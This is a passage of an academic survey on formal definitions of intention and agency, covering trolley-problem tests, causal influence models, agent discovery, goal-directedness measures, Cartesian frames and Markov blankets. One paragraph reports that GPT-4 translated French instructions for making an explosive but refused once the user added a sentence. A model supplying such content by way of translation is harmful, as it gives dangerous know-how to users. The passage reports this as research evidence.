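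Compagno proposes finding out which effects matter by blocking one of them and watching whether the action changes, a procedure he calls interference. Sport leads to medals, weight loss, fitness and a longer life. If officials bar a randomly chosen group of athletes from competitions and that group still trains as much as the others, medals were probably not among their reasons. An ordinary causal experiment would instead stop people from training and count their medals.

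Compagno starts by assuming that one variable is an action. He says this assumption is separate from the causal model and that interference depends on it. So the procedure cannot show whether the movement was an action.

### Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, ask what the agent would do if an effect were certain to happen anyway. Their agent has probabilities over causal models and their background conditions, and a utility for each way things could turn out. Let EU(a) be the expected utility of act a, and let EU(a′; O ← a) be the expected utility of another act a′ if the variables in O took the values that a would have given them. By doing a, the agent intends to affect the variables in O if:

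1. EU(a) ≤ EU(a′; O ← a) for at least one alternative a′.
2. No smaller set of variables within O meets the first condition.

She also intends to affect each variable in such a set. The idea is that once these variables have the values she wants, she has no further motive for doing a.

In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and somebody can pull a lever to send it down a side track, where it will kill one man. Suppose each death has a utility of −1 and nothing else matters.

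| What is certain to happen anyway | Utility of pulling | Utility of not pulling | Does she intend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1 | −5 | |
| The five survive | −1 | 0 | Yes |
| The man on the side track dies | −1 | −6 | No |

Suppose a woman pulls a lever to divert a trolley from five people toward one man. If the five were going to survive anyway, she would do better to leave the lever alone, so she pulls it to save them. If the man were going to die anyway, she would still pull it, because otherwise all six would die. She therefore doesn't pull it in order to kill him, and his death is a side effect.

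The second condition matters when somebody has several reasons. Suppose the man on the side track is about to blow up ten other people. Pulling the lever still scores −1, but not pulling now scores −15. If the five were certain to be rescued, not pulling would score −10, and if the man were certain to die, it would score −6. Both are still worse than pulling. If both results were certain, not pulling would score −1, the same as pulling. Neither result by itself would be enough to make her leave the lever alone, so she intends both.

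A variable can also take a value the agent hoped to avoid. For example, a surgeon operates on a man with lung cancer, knowing the operation may kill him, and it does. She intended to affect whether he lived but did not intend his death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add that an agent intends to *bring about* a particular value only if she considers it possible and no other possible value has a higher expected utility. They admit that "hopes" is sometimes the better word, as when somebody buys a lottery ticket.

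Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test can give a different answer from Compagno's. Suppose a woman sets an alarm that both rings and flashes, and either would wake her. If the ringing were certain anyway, she would not bother to set the alarm, so on their test she intends the ringing and, by the same reasoning, the flashing. But if somebody disabled the bell, she would still set the alarm for the light, so Compagno's interference test would suggest that the ringing was not among her reasons. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's answer seems better here, since she is relying on both.

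### How many variables there are between hitting and killing

In another version of the trolley problem, the side track loops back to the main one, and the trolley will miss the five only because the man's body stops it. Most people think it is worse to pull the lever in this case. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner first model it with separate variables for whether the trolley hits the man, whether he dies and whether the trolley stops. If the trolley were certain to hit him whether or not the agent pulled the lever, it would stop, and not pulling would score −1, the same as pulling. The agent therefore intends the trolley to hit him. If only his death were certain, not pulling would let the trolley kill the five and would score −6, so the agent does not intend to kill him.

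Without the variable for hitting, the man's death is what stops the trolley in the model. If his death were certain, the five would survive and not pulling would score −1. She now intends to kill him, although her wishes and the events are the same as before. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think this smaller model suits someone who cannot imagine the trolley hitting the man without killing him, and they accept that intention depends on the model.

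An agent's intentions also depend on which alternatives we compare. In one of their examples, a man can take a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend, a job that pays the same and pleases his parents, or no job. The money is worth 5 to him, his girlfriend's admiration 3 and his parents' happiness 2, and working lowers the total by 1. He takes the first job, which is worth 7. Compared with having no job, he intends both to earn the money and to impress his girlfriend, because if he could get either one without working, he would still take the job for the other. Compared with the second job, he intends only to impress his girlfriend, since he would have earned the money either way.

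People may ordinarily talk this way, because "why did you do that?" often means "why did you do that instead of what we expected?" But then what he intended depends on the comparison we choose, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave that choice to the modeller.

### Outcomes an agent cannot influence

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, keep the basic test but find a fault in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of bringing something about. Suppose a program recommends videos and gets utility when the user watches them. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which gives the program the most utility but which it cannot influence. Because the program intends to affect whether the user watches, the definition implies that it intends to bring about this best outcome, and that it does not intend ordinary watching.

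Ward and colleagues use structural causal influence models, which are in effect causal games with one player and one decision. They ask whether an agent intentionally causes an outcome in a particular *setting* (one assignment of values to the exogenous variables). Their test makes the outcome certain only in some settings, which must be the smallest set that makes an alternative at least as good.

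In one of their examples, a spy sends an enemy submarine a false signal to lure it into a minefield, which may lie to the east or the west. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the submarine receives the signal 80% of the time and otherwise picks a direction at random. Signalling towards the mines leads it there with probability 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9, while the spy's only alternative, signalling away from them, leads it there with probability 0.1. If the submarine were certain to reach the mines whenever it received a signal, signalling away would work equally well, with probability 0.9, so the spy intentionally causes the result in the settings where the signal arrives. When no signal arrives, the spy's choice doesn't affect where the submarine goes. Those settings make no difference to the comparison, so the spy does not intentionally cause the result in them, even if the submarine hits a mine.

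Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, her decision is an actual cause of it in her own model of the world, and that the graph must contain a directed path from her decision through the outcome to one of her utilities. If Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and the fire destroys Alice's car, no path leads from the car to anything Bob cares about, so he does not intend to destroy it. The fire is on the path to the money, so he can intend it as a means.

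Their definition deliberately excludes what lawyers call indirect intent. Someone who bombs a plane to collect the insurance on it may be indifferent to the passengers, but the law can treat their deaths as intended because they were almost certain. Logicians have the opposite problem, because a simple logic of intention can imply that people intend the consequences of whatever they intend. *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) blocks several such inferences by relating intentions to decision problems and to what a sentence is about. It does not yet include the agent's beliefs, which both causal definitions require.

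### Reading intentions from behaviour

Nobody can inspect the causal model in another person's head, so Ward and colleagues also offer a behavioural test. The test is to make an outcome certain and see whether the agent changes her policy. They prove that this test agrees with the original definition if the agent would choose the best policy under every intervention and would depart from her alternative policy only for a strictly better result.

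Ward and colleagues apply the test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which a program learns to reach a coin at the right-hand end of each level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the program, it ignored the coin and kept moving to the end, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for what it did. A program trained with coins in many places did change course. They note that checking every combination of outcomes would be infeasible.

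In another test, the language model GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Its behaviour changed once the user's knowledge was certain, so on a naive reading GPT-4 had intended to give him that knowledge. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may have revealed what the text was about, or made GPT-4 give more weight to avoiding harm. This resembles the doctor's pill that works by raising her patients' hopes, because the sentence may affect the behaviour in some way other than through the outcome it was supposed to guarantee.

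*Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis, discusses Ward and colleagues' definition among related work. It looks for evidence of intention by modelling the agent's knowledge as a Markov decision process, which specifies how each act changes the chances of the next state. The thesis says there is still no consensus on a formal definition, and notes that a well-known textbook called the attempt to find one "the road to hell". *Intentionality is a Design Decision* (2026) cites Velleman, as well as Ward and colleagues, in work on measuring "functional intentionality" in AI systems.

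### Do the formal definitions exclude the climber?

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner have a separate definition of intending an *action*, which requires that the agent performed it, that she had at least one alternative, and that no alternative had a higher expected utility. They argue that the climber did not intend to let go because he had no alternative when his hand opened, just as someone having an epileptic seizure has none.

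The climber did not intend to let go, but the definition does not produce this verdict. If the model gives him two options, holding on and letting go, then letting go has the higher expected utility given his own beliefs and preferences, and he did let go, so the definition implies that he intended it. To say instead that he had only one option, we must already have judged that he had lost control of his hand.

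Ward and colleagues also discuss a case of Chisholm's in which Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. The thought agitates him so much that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Their definition implies that Louis did not intend this, because he thought the pedestrian was a stranger and would have preferred not to hit him, and they also explain the case by his beliefs. But if Louis recognises his uncle an instant before the agitation makes him swerve, hitting the pedestrian is what he wants most. The definition then counts it as intended, unless we again say that he had no options. So it gives the right answer in the original case because Louis does not recognise his uncle, not because he loses control of the car.

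The definition also excludes too much. Someone who lights a cigarette while believing she would be better off without it has chosen an act with lower expected utility, so under the definition she does not intend to light it. One could assign her a higher utility for smoking, but the only evidence for it would be that she smoked.

Ward and colleagues say they define the intention *with which* somebody acts, which differs from intentional action, so they do not claim to exclude the climber. If we treat his loosening grip as a decision, their definition implies that he intends to be rid of the weight, because he would have had no reason to let go if the weight were going to disappear anyway. The behavioural test can give the same answer, because if he had known that the weight was about to disappear, the thought of letting go might never have occurred to him and his hand would have stayed closed.

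But the proof that the two tests agree requires an agent who would respond well to *every* intervention, and the climber probably would not. If letting go would also send him over the edge, somebody in control of his hand would hold on, but the frightened climber might well slip anyway. The requirement partly explains control, much as Peacocke's condition does. But nobody can respond in the best possible way to everything, and a weaker requirement would need a limit on how much an agent can fail and still be acting.

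Legal definitions have the same gap. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) uses one from the legal philosopher Antony Duff. Under this definition, a person intends an outcome if she wants it, believes that her act might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. The paper argues that a program that learns from rewards might meet these conditions without planning, though it concedes that this may stretch the word "belief". The climber wants to be rid of the weight, believes that letting go would achieve this, and lets go because of that belief, so he meets the conditions too, unless "acts" already excludes accidents.

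*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses "intention" for the choice an agent is about to carry out. It proposes interrupting the agent just before she acts, recording that choice, and letting her deliberate again. If Davidson's climber were interrupted just before his hand opened, his recorded choice would presumably not be to let go, so this method handles his case better than the tests based on utility do. It works less well for the climber who has already decided to let go in a minute, because his recorded choice might match what his hand then does by accident.

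All these methods require someone to specify which system is the agent and what its options are, and most also require its utilities. The tests do little to check these inputs. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a rock that blocks a pipe because it happens to be the right size. If we treat the rock's position as its decision, give it the option of lying beside the pipe, and let its utility rise as the flow of water falls, then it passes Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test for intending to stop the water, because lying beside the pipe would be just as good if the pipe were certain to be blocked anyway.

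## Identifying an agent by how a system adapts

A rock that happens to fit a pipe can pass a test for intention, but only if somebody has already decided to treat it as an agent. The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested that such a decision is reasonable if it helps us predict what the thing does. We predict some things, such as planets, from the laws of physics, which he calls the "physical stance". We predict others, such as animals, by supposing that they choose rationally given their beliefs and desires, which he calls the "intentional stance".

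### Agent or device?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn Dennett's idea into a calculation. They start with a record of a system's inputs and outputs and compare two kinds of explanation for it. A "device" explanation is a rule linking inputs to outputs. An "agent" explanation is a goal, plus the assumption that the system usually takes the best action for reaching it. Let M_d be the probability of the outputs averaged over all the device rules considered, and M_g their probability averaged over all the goals. If both kinds of explanation are equally likely at the outset, Bayes' rule gives:

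P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

A falling stone is best described as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" does not explain why it follows a parabola. The neural network that chose moves for the Go program AlphaGo is best described as an agent, because "it wants to win at Go" is short, while a mechanical description would be a huge list of numbers. A thermostat falls in between, since "heat when the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple.

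Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. They allowed four goals, one for each balloon, and device rules that depended only on the triangle's last move and what was in front of it. When the triangle ran in circles, the method classified it as almost certainly a device. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, its moves were over 900 times more probable under the agent explanation than under the device explanation. Because the blue balloon was hard to reach, the triangle still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to get there instead of the necessary 36.

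These results depend on which explanations the observer allows. A triangle that changed its target halfway looked like a device until Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to switch goals. A triangle that followed the walls also looked like a device, but the list of goals did not include "avoid walls". Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence and call the result a subjective probability.

Kenton and colleagues object that if a system makes only one choice between two options, its behaviour is already so simple that describing it in terms of a goal cannot be any shorter. They also object that the method considers only what a system actually does, so it may classify the rock as an agent because the rock is ideally placed to stop the water.

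### Acting differently if the world were different

Kenton and colleagues propose instead that an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The rock would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) builds on this definition in its account of "functional agency", which concerns only what a system does, whether or not it experiences anything.

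The definition separates cases that Pearl's do-operator represents in the same way. Suppose somebody alters the barometer so that pressing the needle down makes it spring up. An experimenter who wants a low reading will stop pressing once she knows this. The sleeper's arm will still fall, and rust will still seize the needle. The definition therefore excludes both cases, and we do not have to stipulate how many choices the sleeper has. The frightened climber is harder to exclude, because he would have kept his grip if letting go could not have rid him of the weight.

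To express the definition in a causal model, Kenton and colleagues give each ordinary variable a *mechanism variable*, which determines how the ordinary variable depends on its direct causes. In their example of the mouse on the ice, the ordinary variables are the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. The mechanism for the choice is the mouse's decision rule. The mechanism for the position is p, the probability that the mouse moves the way it chose, and the mechanism for getting the cheese is q, the probability that the cheese is on the right.

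Going right is worth pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), and going left is worth p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q. The first row below is the original case, and the others show what happens if somebody moves the cheese, changes the ice or does both.

| Chance of moving as chosen (p) | Chance that the cheese is on the right (q) | Value of right | Value of left | Best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Go right |
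| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Go left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Go left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Go right |

A mouse that learns over many rounds will change its rule when p or q changes, so the graph has arrows from p and q to the rule. Changing p or q for every round, which was a pre-policy intervention in the causal game, is a *mechanism intervention* here. Putting the mouse on the left in a single round, which was a post-policy intervention, is an *object-level intervention*. This changes the mouse's position but not its rule, so it cannot show whether the mouse adapts.

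The arrows between mechanisms run opposite to the order of events. The mouse's choice affects whether it gets the cheese, but the mechanism for getting the cheese affects the mouse's rule for choosing. Kenton and colleagues note that this fits the researcher Scott Garrabrant's description of agents as ways for the future to influence the past. The mouse learns from earlier rounds, so this influence doesn't require anything to travel back in time.

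Researchers often assume that mechanisms do not affect each other. The law relating altitude to temperature, for instance, is the same in a mountainous country as in a flat one. An agent is an exception, because its decision rule changes when other mechanisms do.

### From experiments to a graph

An arrow between mechanisms does not yet show which variable is a decision or what the decision is for. Kenton and colleagues find this out with further interventions:

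1. Choose two variables, W and V, and hold all the others fixed, including the mechanisms. Change W, and draw an arrow from W to V if the distribution of V changes. Do this for every pair.
2. Wherever an arrow runs from W's mechanism to V's mechanism, stop W from affecting anything else. If V's mechanism still responds to W's mechanism, W matters for its own sake.
3. Stop V from affecting anything else instead. If V's mechanism no longer responds, it was responding because of what V could bring about.
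4. If the arrow passes both tests, label V a decision and W a utility.
5. Put decisions and utilities that these arrows connect into the same group, and treat each group as one agent.

In the mouse example, getting the cheese has no further effects in the model, so step 2 changes nothing and the mouse still responds to where the cheese usually is. If its choice no longer affected its position, it would have no reason to respond. Its choice is therefore a decision, and getting the cheese is a utility. The mouse also adapts to the ice, but it would stop if its position made no difference to getting the cheese, so its position is only a means to getting it.

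Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct graph under five assumptions. One is that agents respond optimally to every mechanism intervention, and another is that only decisions pass the tests in steps 2 and 3. The proof therefore assumes, and cannot show, that everything that adapts as the tests require is an agent. Under weaker conditions, the procedure still finds the decisions but may also label other things as decisions.

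The procedure can also miscount the agents. If a robot helps a person and they share a utility, the procedure treats them as a single agent. In another case, Ann's choice affects only Ben's payoff, and she can influence her own payoff only by affecting which rule Ben adopts. The procedure classifies her choice as chance.

### Thermostats and their makers

Suppose somebody changes a heater so that it cools the room. An existing thermostat will still switch the heater on when the room is cold, making the room colder, so the thermostat is not an agent under this definition. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat *together with its design process* is an agent. Similarly, for most programs trained by reward, they count the training process as an agent but generally not the finished program,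 which would need retraining to adapt. In their view, much of the goal-directedness of simple agents comes from the process that created them.

This is plausible, but it means that whether a thing counts as an agent, or part of one, depends on how much of its history we include. For example, a rock in a pipe would be part of an agent if a plumber had picked it because it fitted, but not if it had rolled there.

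Which variables count as decisions or utilities also depends on what else the model includes. Kenton and colleagues consider a thermometer's blueprint, the thermometer itself, and whether its readings are correct. With all three included, the blueprint is a decision and correctness is a utility. If the model leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision, because a different one would have been built if people measured temperature on another scale. Leaving out correctness instead makes the thermometer the utility, with the blueprint still the decision. By the same reasoning, the barometer's reading could be a decision in a model that included whether the reading was correct but left out whoever made the instrument.

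These labels do not contradict each other, because the mechanism variables mean different things in different models. The thermometer's mechanism describes how builders follow a blueprint if the model includes the blueprint, and which thermometers get built if it does not. But a decision node does not imply that the object at that node decides anything.

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) extend this point to every part of a common definition of agency, on which an agent is separate from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that an observer cannot judge whether a system meets any of these conditions without first making some independent choice. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing so. Their argument about adaptation also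 applies to a working thermostat, which adapts in the sense that it turns the heating on and off, but not in the sense that it changes its rule for when to do so.

Abel and colleagues call such choices arbitrary, which seems too strong. Someone who wants to know whether a thermostat will cope with a reversed heater has good reason to ask about its rule rather than its output. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest that predictive or explanatory power might help us choose, and they leave a formal proof of their claim to future work.

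### What makes a variable a mechanism?

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) object that Kenton and colleagues do not define what makes a variable a mechanism. Suppose a mouse can tell whether some cheese is on its left or its right, and always goes towards it. We can describe this with three ordinary variables: where the cheese is, which way the mouse goes, and whether it gets the cheese. Kenton and colleagues' procedure finds no agent in this description, but it does find one if we redraw the same causal relations with some of the variables labelled as mechanisms.

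When a situation repeats, Kenton and colleagues distinguish a mechanism, which stays the same from round to round while the mouse learns, from an ordinary variable, which can change within a round. A mouse that looks for the cheese in every round is therefore using information, which leaves open whether it would adapt its *rule*. This makes the distinction more definite, but someone still has to decide what counts as a round. Whether the mouse is reading its surroundings or learning a new rule may depend only on how often the cheese moves.

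### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues avoid mechanism variables by returning to prediction. They propose a variable that might be a decision and a utility function it might serve, and measure how much better we can predict the decision by assuming it serves this utility. To allow for different levels of competence, they take each expected utility the system could achieve and find the most random policy that achieves it, so that the prediction assumes as little as possible beyond the goal.

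For a single decision, such a policy chooses option d with a probability proportional to exp(β × EU(d)), where EU(d) is the option's expected utility. If β is 0, the choice is random, and as β increases, the best option becomes more and more likely. They pick the value of β that best predicts the actual behaviour. With n options, the score is:

(average log probability of the actual choices) − log(1/n).

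The second term removes whatever accuracy one could get by guessing at random. For a mouse choosing between going towards the cheese and going away from it, natural logarithms give these scores:

| What the mouse does | Best prediction that it goes towards the cheese | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes towards the cheese | 100% | 0 + 0.69 = 0.69 |
| Goes towards it 80% of the time | 80% | −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19 |
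| Chooses at random | 50% | −0.69 + 0.69 = 0 |

A mouse that always *avoids* the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues think this makes sense if we want to know how likely the mouse's performance is to be an accident, but they also mention the option of giving such a mouse a negative score.

The rock can also get the maximum score. If it can only lie in the pipe or beside it, and it always lies in the pipe, it scores 0.69 for stopping the water. But MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as an amount of evidence, and 0.69 is very little. We would get the same amount from seeing a coin land heads once when we suspect it has two heads. A longer task can provide much more evidence.

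They show this with a program on a grid of 40 squares that tries to reach a goal without going over a cliff. The best policy scored 37.8 when the goal was a single square, but 16.8 when the goal covered three squares and 18.9 when it covered four, because a bigger goal is easier to reach by accident. When they searched for the utility function that best explained the program's behaviour, the score stayed between about 32 and 35 for every size of goal, since the program always headed for the nearest goal squares.

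The search needs limits, because any system that behaves predictably can seem to have the goal of doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore measure goal-directedness towards a chosen set of variables, which can leave out the system's own actions. If the set leaves out what the system is actually aiming at, the score may be misleadingly low.

The measure also covers only the conditions in which the system has been running. Two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if a small difference at the start leads them to different places. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues might distinguish a system's real goals from those that merely fit its past behaviour. This seems right, since we can tell that a rock that has always blocked the pipe doesn't have that goal only by widening the pipe.

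### Agents made of other agents

Some programs that learn from rewards have two parts, a critic that predicts the reward for each action and an actor that uses those predictions to choose actions. Kenton and colleagues' procedure identifies both parts as agents. The actor aims for a high prediction and the critic aims for an accurate one, so neither aims for the reward itself. Yet the whole program seems to pursue reward. Kenton and colleagues proposed a simpler model with one reward-seeking agent but did not prove that it validly describes the same system.

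Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) supply the proof in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. They count a simpler model as valid if corresponding interventions on its mechanisms and those of the original model lead to corresponding results, and they show that the one-agent model meets this condition. They call a mechanism an agent, relative to a utility function, if it responds rationally to that function in every situation. They point out that this makes everything an agent relative to a constant utility function, because no response is better than any other. A *non-trivial* agent must also respond differently in at least two situations, which the rock does not do.

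They also prove a limit on how far redescription can create agents. Roughly, if none of the mechanisms in a part of the detailed model respond to anything, that part cannot become a non-trivial agent in a simpler model. This holds only if the simpler model preserves all distinctions among the part's direct causes and every intervention in the simpler model corresponds to one in the detailed model. Under these conditions, agency depends less on the observer than Abel and colleagues suggest, because grouping unresponsive mechanisms together does not make them adaptive.

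Jørgensen and colleagues then ask when a country behaves like one agent. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much pollution to allow. They changed the citizens' preferences and predicted the outcome by treating each country as a single player with its own utility function. Compared with predicting that nothing would change, this reduced the error by 95.0% under Vickrey–Clarke–Groves voting, which charges voters for the costs they impose on others, and by 88.6% when the median vote won. When a randomly chosen citizen decided, the error rose by 9.3%. They trained a neural network to map citizens' preferences to their country's, so the last result could reflect a failure of training or a lack of collective agency.

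### Who moves the cheese

All these methods start from a system somebody has already described. Orseau and colleagues need no interventions, but they assume a clearly identified system with known inputs and outputs. MacDermott and colleagues must be able to try different policies in the system's environment, because records of its behaviour are not enough. Kenton and colleagues need a list of variables and an outside experimenter who can measure and set both the variables and their mechanisms. To measure the mouse's rule, for instance, the experimenter has to watch many rounds (strictly, infinitely many) after the mouse has stopped learning.

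The interventions must also change only what they are supposed to change. If moving the cheese leaves a trail of scent, the mouse may respond to the scent instead of to the new odds. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald found that sensible-looking requirements can make a causal model impossible to refute, and the same problem arises when deciding which acts count as clean interventions.

The mouse must also be able to find out about the change. If somebody moves the cheese and the mouse still goes right, it may not be an agent, or it may not have noticed the move. We can explain a change to a person and ask whether they have understood, but the best sign that an unfamiliar system has noticed may be that it adapts, which is what we were trying to test. A failure to adapt is therefore weaker evidence against agency than adapting is for it.

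Kenton and colleagues avoid defining agents and actions in terms of each other. They define an agent by how it responds to interventions, and whatever carries out an intervention need not be an agent. But they leave interventions unexplained. Testing whether the person who moves the cheese is an agent would require something outside the model to change what moving the cheese achieves.

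## Drawing the boundary between an agent and its environment

An experimenter testing whether a mouse adapts must already know which part of the scene is the mouse. Suppose instead we have only the whole scene, described as a set of ways the world could go, and must work out where the agent ends and its environment begins. We are looking for an *embedded agent*, one that is part of the world it acts on.

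### Options, environments and worlds

*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020) represents a division of the world into agent and environment as a triple (A, E, ·) over a set W of possible worlds. A is the set of the agent's options, and E is the set of ways the environment could be. The function · maps an option a and an environment e to the resulting world, a · e. The name alludes to Descartes because the agent in a frame is separate from its environment, like a Cartesian soul.

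In Garrabrant's main example, it either rains or stays sunny, and a person either carries an umbrella or does not, which makes four possible worlds. If she must decide before she can see the weather, she has two options, to carry the umbrella or not. If she can look outside first, she has four, because she can also choose to carry it only if it rains or only if it is sunny.

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
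| Carry an umbrella | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |
| Carry none | none, rain | none, sun |
| Carry one only if it rains | umbrella, rain | none, sun |
| Carry one only if it is sunny | none, rain | umbrella, sun |

An event S is a set of worlds, such as the two worlds with an umbrella. Garrabrant defines what an agent can do and find out by looking for patterns in the table:

- S is *ensurable* if at least one row lies entirely inside S.
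- S is *preventable* if at least one row lies entirely outside S.
- S is *controllable* if it is both ensurable and preventable.
- S is *observable* if, for any two options a₀ and a₁, the agent also has an option that gives the same world as a₀ whenever its result is in S, and the same world as a₁ whenever its result is outside S.

With only two options, she controls whether she carries an umbrella. The only events she can observe are the two trivial ones, the set of all worlds and the empty set. With all four options, she can also observe whether it rains, because for any two rows there is a row that matches the first in the rain and the second in the sun. "Observing" the rain means only that she can make her choice depend on it. She now also controls whether her umbrella matches the weather.

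Control in this sense is more demanding than the deliberative stit, because the agent must also have an option that guarantees the opposite outcome.

Garrabrant also adds a third column, in which a meteor hits the earth before the person is born. Every row now contains the meteor world, so she no longer controls anything, although she can ensure that there is either an umbrella or a meteor. The meteor counts as observable because her options make no difference when it strikes. To describe what she can do if there is no meteor, we have to delete the third column.

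### Nobody observes what they control

Garrabrant proves that no event is both controllable and observable, as long as the environment has at least one possible state. The proof is short:

1. Suppose S is observable, and some column contains a world inside S, reached by option a₀, and a world outside S, reached by option a₁.
2. Since S is observable, the agent must have an option that copies a₁ if its result is in S and copies a₀ if it is not.
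3. In that column, this option cannot lead into S, because it would then be copying a₁, which leads outside. It cannot lead outside S either, because it would then be copying a₀, which leads inside.
4. No such column can therefore exist. But if S is controllable, one row lies inside S and another lies outside it, so every column contains a world of each kind.

If the environment has no possible states, the table has no columns, so the contradiction doesn't arise. Every event is then both controllable and observable, provided the agent has at least one option.

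The result resembles Price's claim that people making a decision must treat whatever they could find out beforehand as fixed. Price relied on an account of deliberation, whereas Garrabrant needs only the table, which does not include time. Garrabrant's *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (2020) takes the result as a hint of an arrow of time, since the facts an agent can observe must in some sense come before the facts she controls.

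### One set of worlds, many agents

The same four worlds allow many other frames, including these:

| Agent | Options | Environments | What the agent controls | What the agent observes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person who looks outside | 4 | 2 | Whether she carries an umbrella, and whether it matches the weather | Whether it rains |
| The weather | 2 | 4 | Whether it rains | Nothing |
| A bystander | 1 | 4 | Nothing | Everything |
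| The person and the weather together | 4 | 1 | Everything | Nothing |

We can make the weather the agent by swapping the rows and columns of the first table. The same mathematics applies to both versions. The bystander counts as observing everything because she has only one option, which trivially carries out every conditional plan she could have.

Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, describe how to move the boundary one choice at a time. Suppose Ann can push the needle or leave it alone, and Ben writes "low" or "high" in the logbook before the weather is determined. As a team they have four options and face two environments, a storm and dry weather, and they control whether the logbook entry is correct. Moving Ben's choice into the environment, which the paper calls "externalizing", leaves Ann with two options and four environments, and she does not control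 whether the entry is correct. The reverse step is "internalizing". An agent can also shrink by making a commitment, which deletes some of its options (rows). Garrabrant and colleagues prove that these two steps account for every subagent of a larger agent: the subagent is a member of a team, and the team is the larger agent after a commitment.

Whether the person has a choice in the model also depends on how finely we describe the worlds. If our worlds record the weather but not the umbrella, all four rows of the umbrella table become identical. Garrabrant and colleagues count options with the same results in every environment as one option, so the person has only one option left and no influence over which world results.

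Frames therefore show what follows from a given boundary, but they do not determine which boundary to draw. They also assume that the agent can choose freely among its options. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* acknowledges this, and describes a frame as something we impose on a world that already includes the agent.

### Boundaries made of probabilities

A rival approach uses the system's statistics to locate the boundary. In a graph of random variables, the *Markov blanket* of a variable consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. Once we know the values of the variables in the blanket, the rest of the graph gives us no further information about the variable.

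*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) adapts an example that Pearl used when he introduced Markov blankets in 1988. A burglar or a cat can cause movement in a house. Movement or a power surge can set off the alarm, and a neighbour who hears the alarm phones the owner. The Markov blanket of "movement" contains the burglar, the cat, the alarm and the power surge. An owner who knew about all four would learn nothing more about movement from the phone call.

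The neuroscientist Karl Friston and others give the blanket a larger role in the free energy principle, which holds that living things persist by minimising a quantity called variational free energy. They divide the states of a system into internal states, external states and a blanket between them. *Is the Free-Energy Principle a Formal Theory of Semantics* divides the blanket further into sensory and active states, and treats internal and external states as independent of each other given the blanket. In *The Markov blankets of life*, Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018) argue that every living system has a blanket, and that small blankets can combine into larger ones, from single cells up to human beings. If this is right, an organism's boundary does not depend on who is observing it.

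Bruineberg and colleagues object that this conflates two ideas. They distinguish a "Pearl blanket", a feature of a model that helps a scientist work out which variables she can ignore, from a "Friston blanket", which is supposed to be a physical boundary between an organism and its surroundings. They argue that inferring the second from the first requires philosophical premises that the mathematics does not supply.

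The barometer illustrates their point. In the original model, the reading has one direct cause, the air pressure, and no effects, so the pressure is its entire Markov blanket. But the air pressure is not the physical edge of the needle. If we add a logbook where somebody records the reading, the blanket also includes the logbook, although the instrument has not changed.

Even if a blanket did follow a cell's membrane, the probabilities alone would not determine which side is the organism. If the inside is independent of the outside given the blanket, then the outside is equally independent of the inside. Exchanging the two sides turns sensory states into active ones and vice versa.

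Some replies concede part of the criticism. In *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022) accept the distinction between blankets as tools and blankets as real boundaries, but see a continuum between the two. *From cognitivism to autopoiesis*, which defends the free energy principle, calls the placement of a blanket "essentially relative and variable", because an organism contains blankets within blankets. *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022) adds that an organism must represent its own boundary to work out what its actions do, and concludes that the blanket is "in the eye of the beholder".

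### Two machines that drive each other

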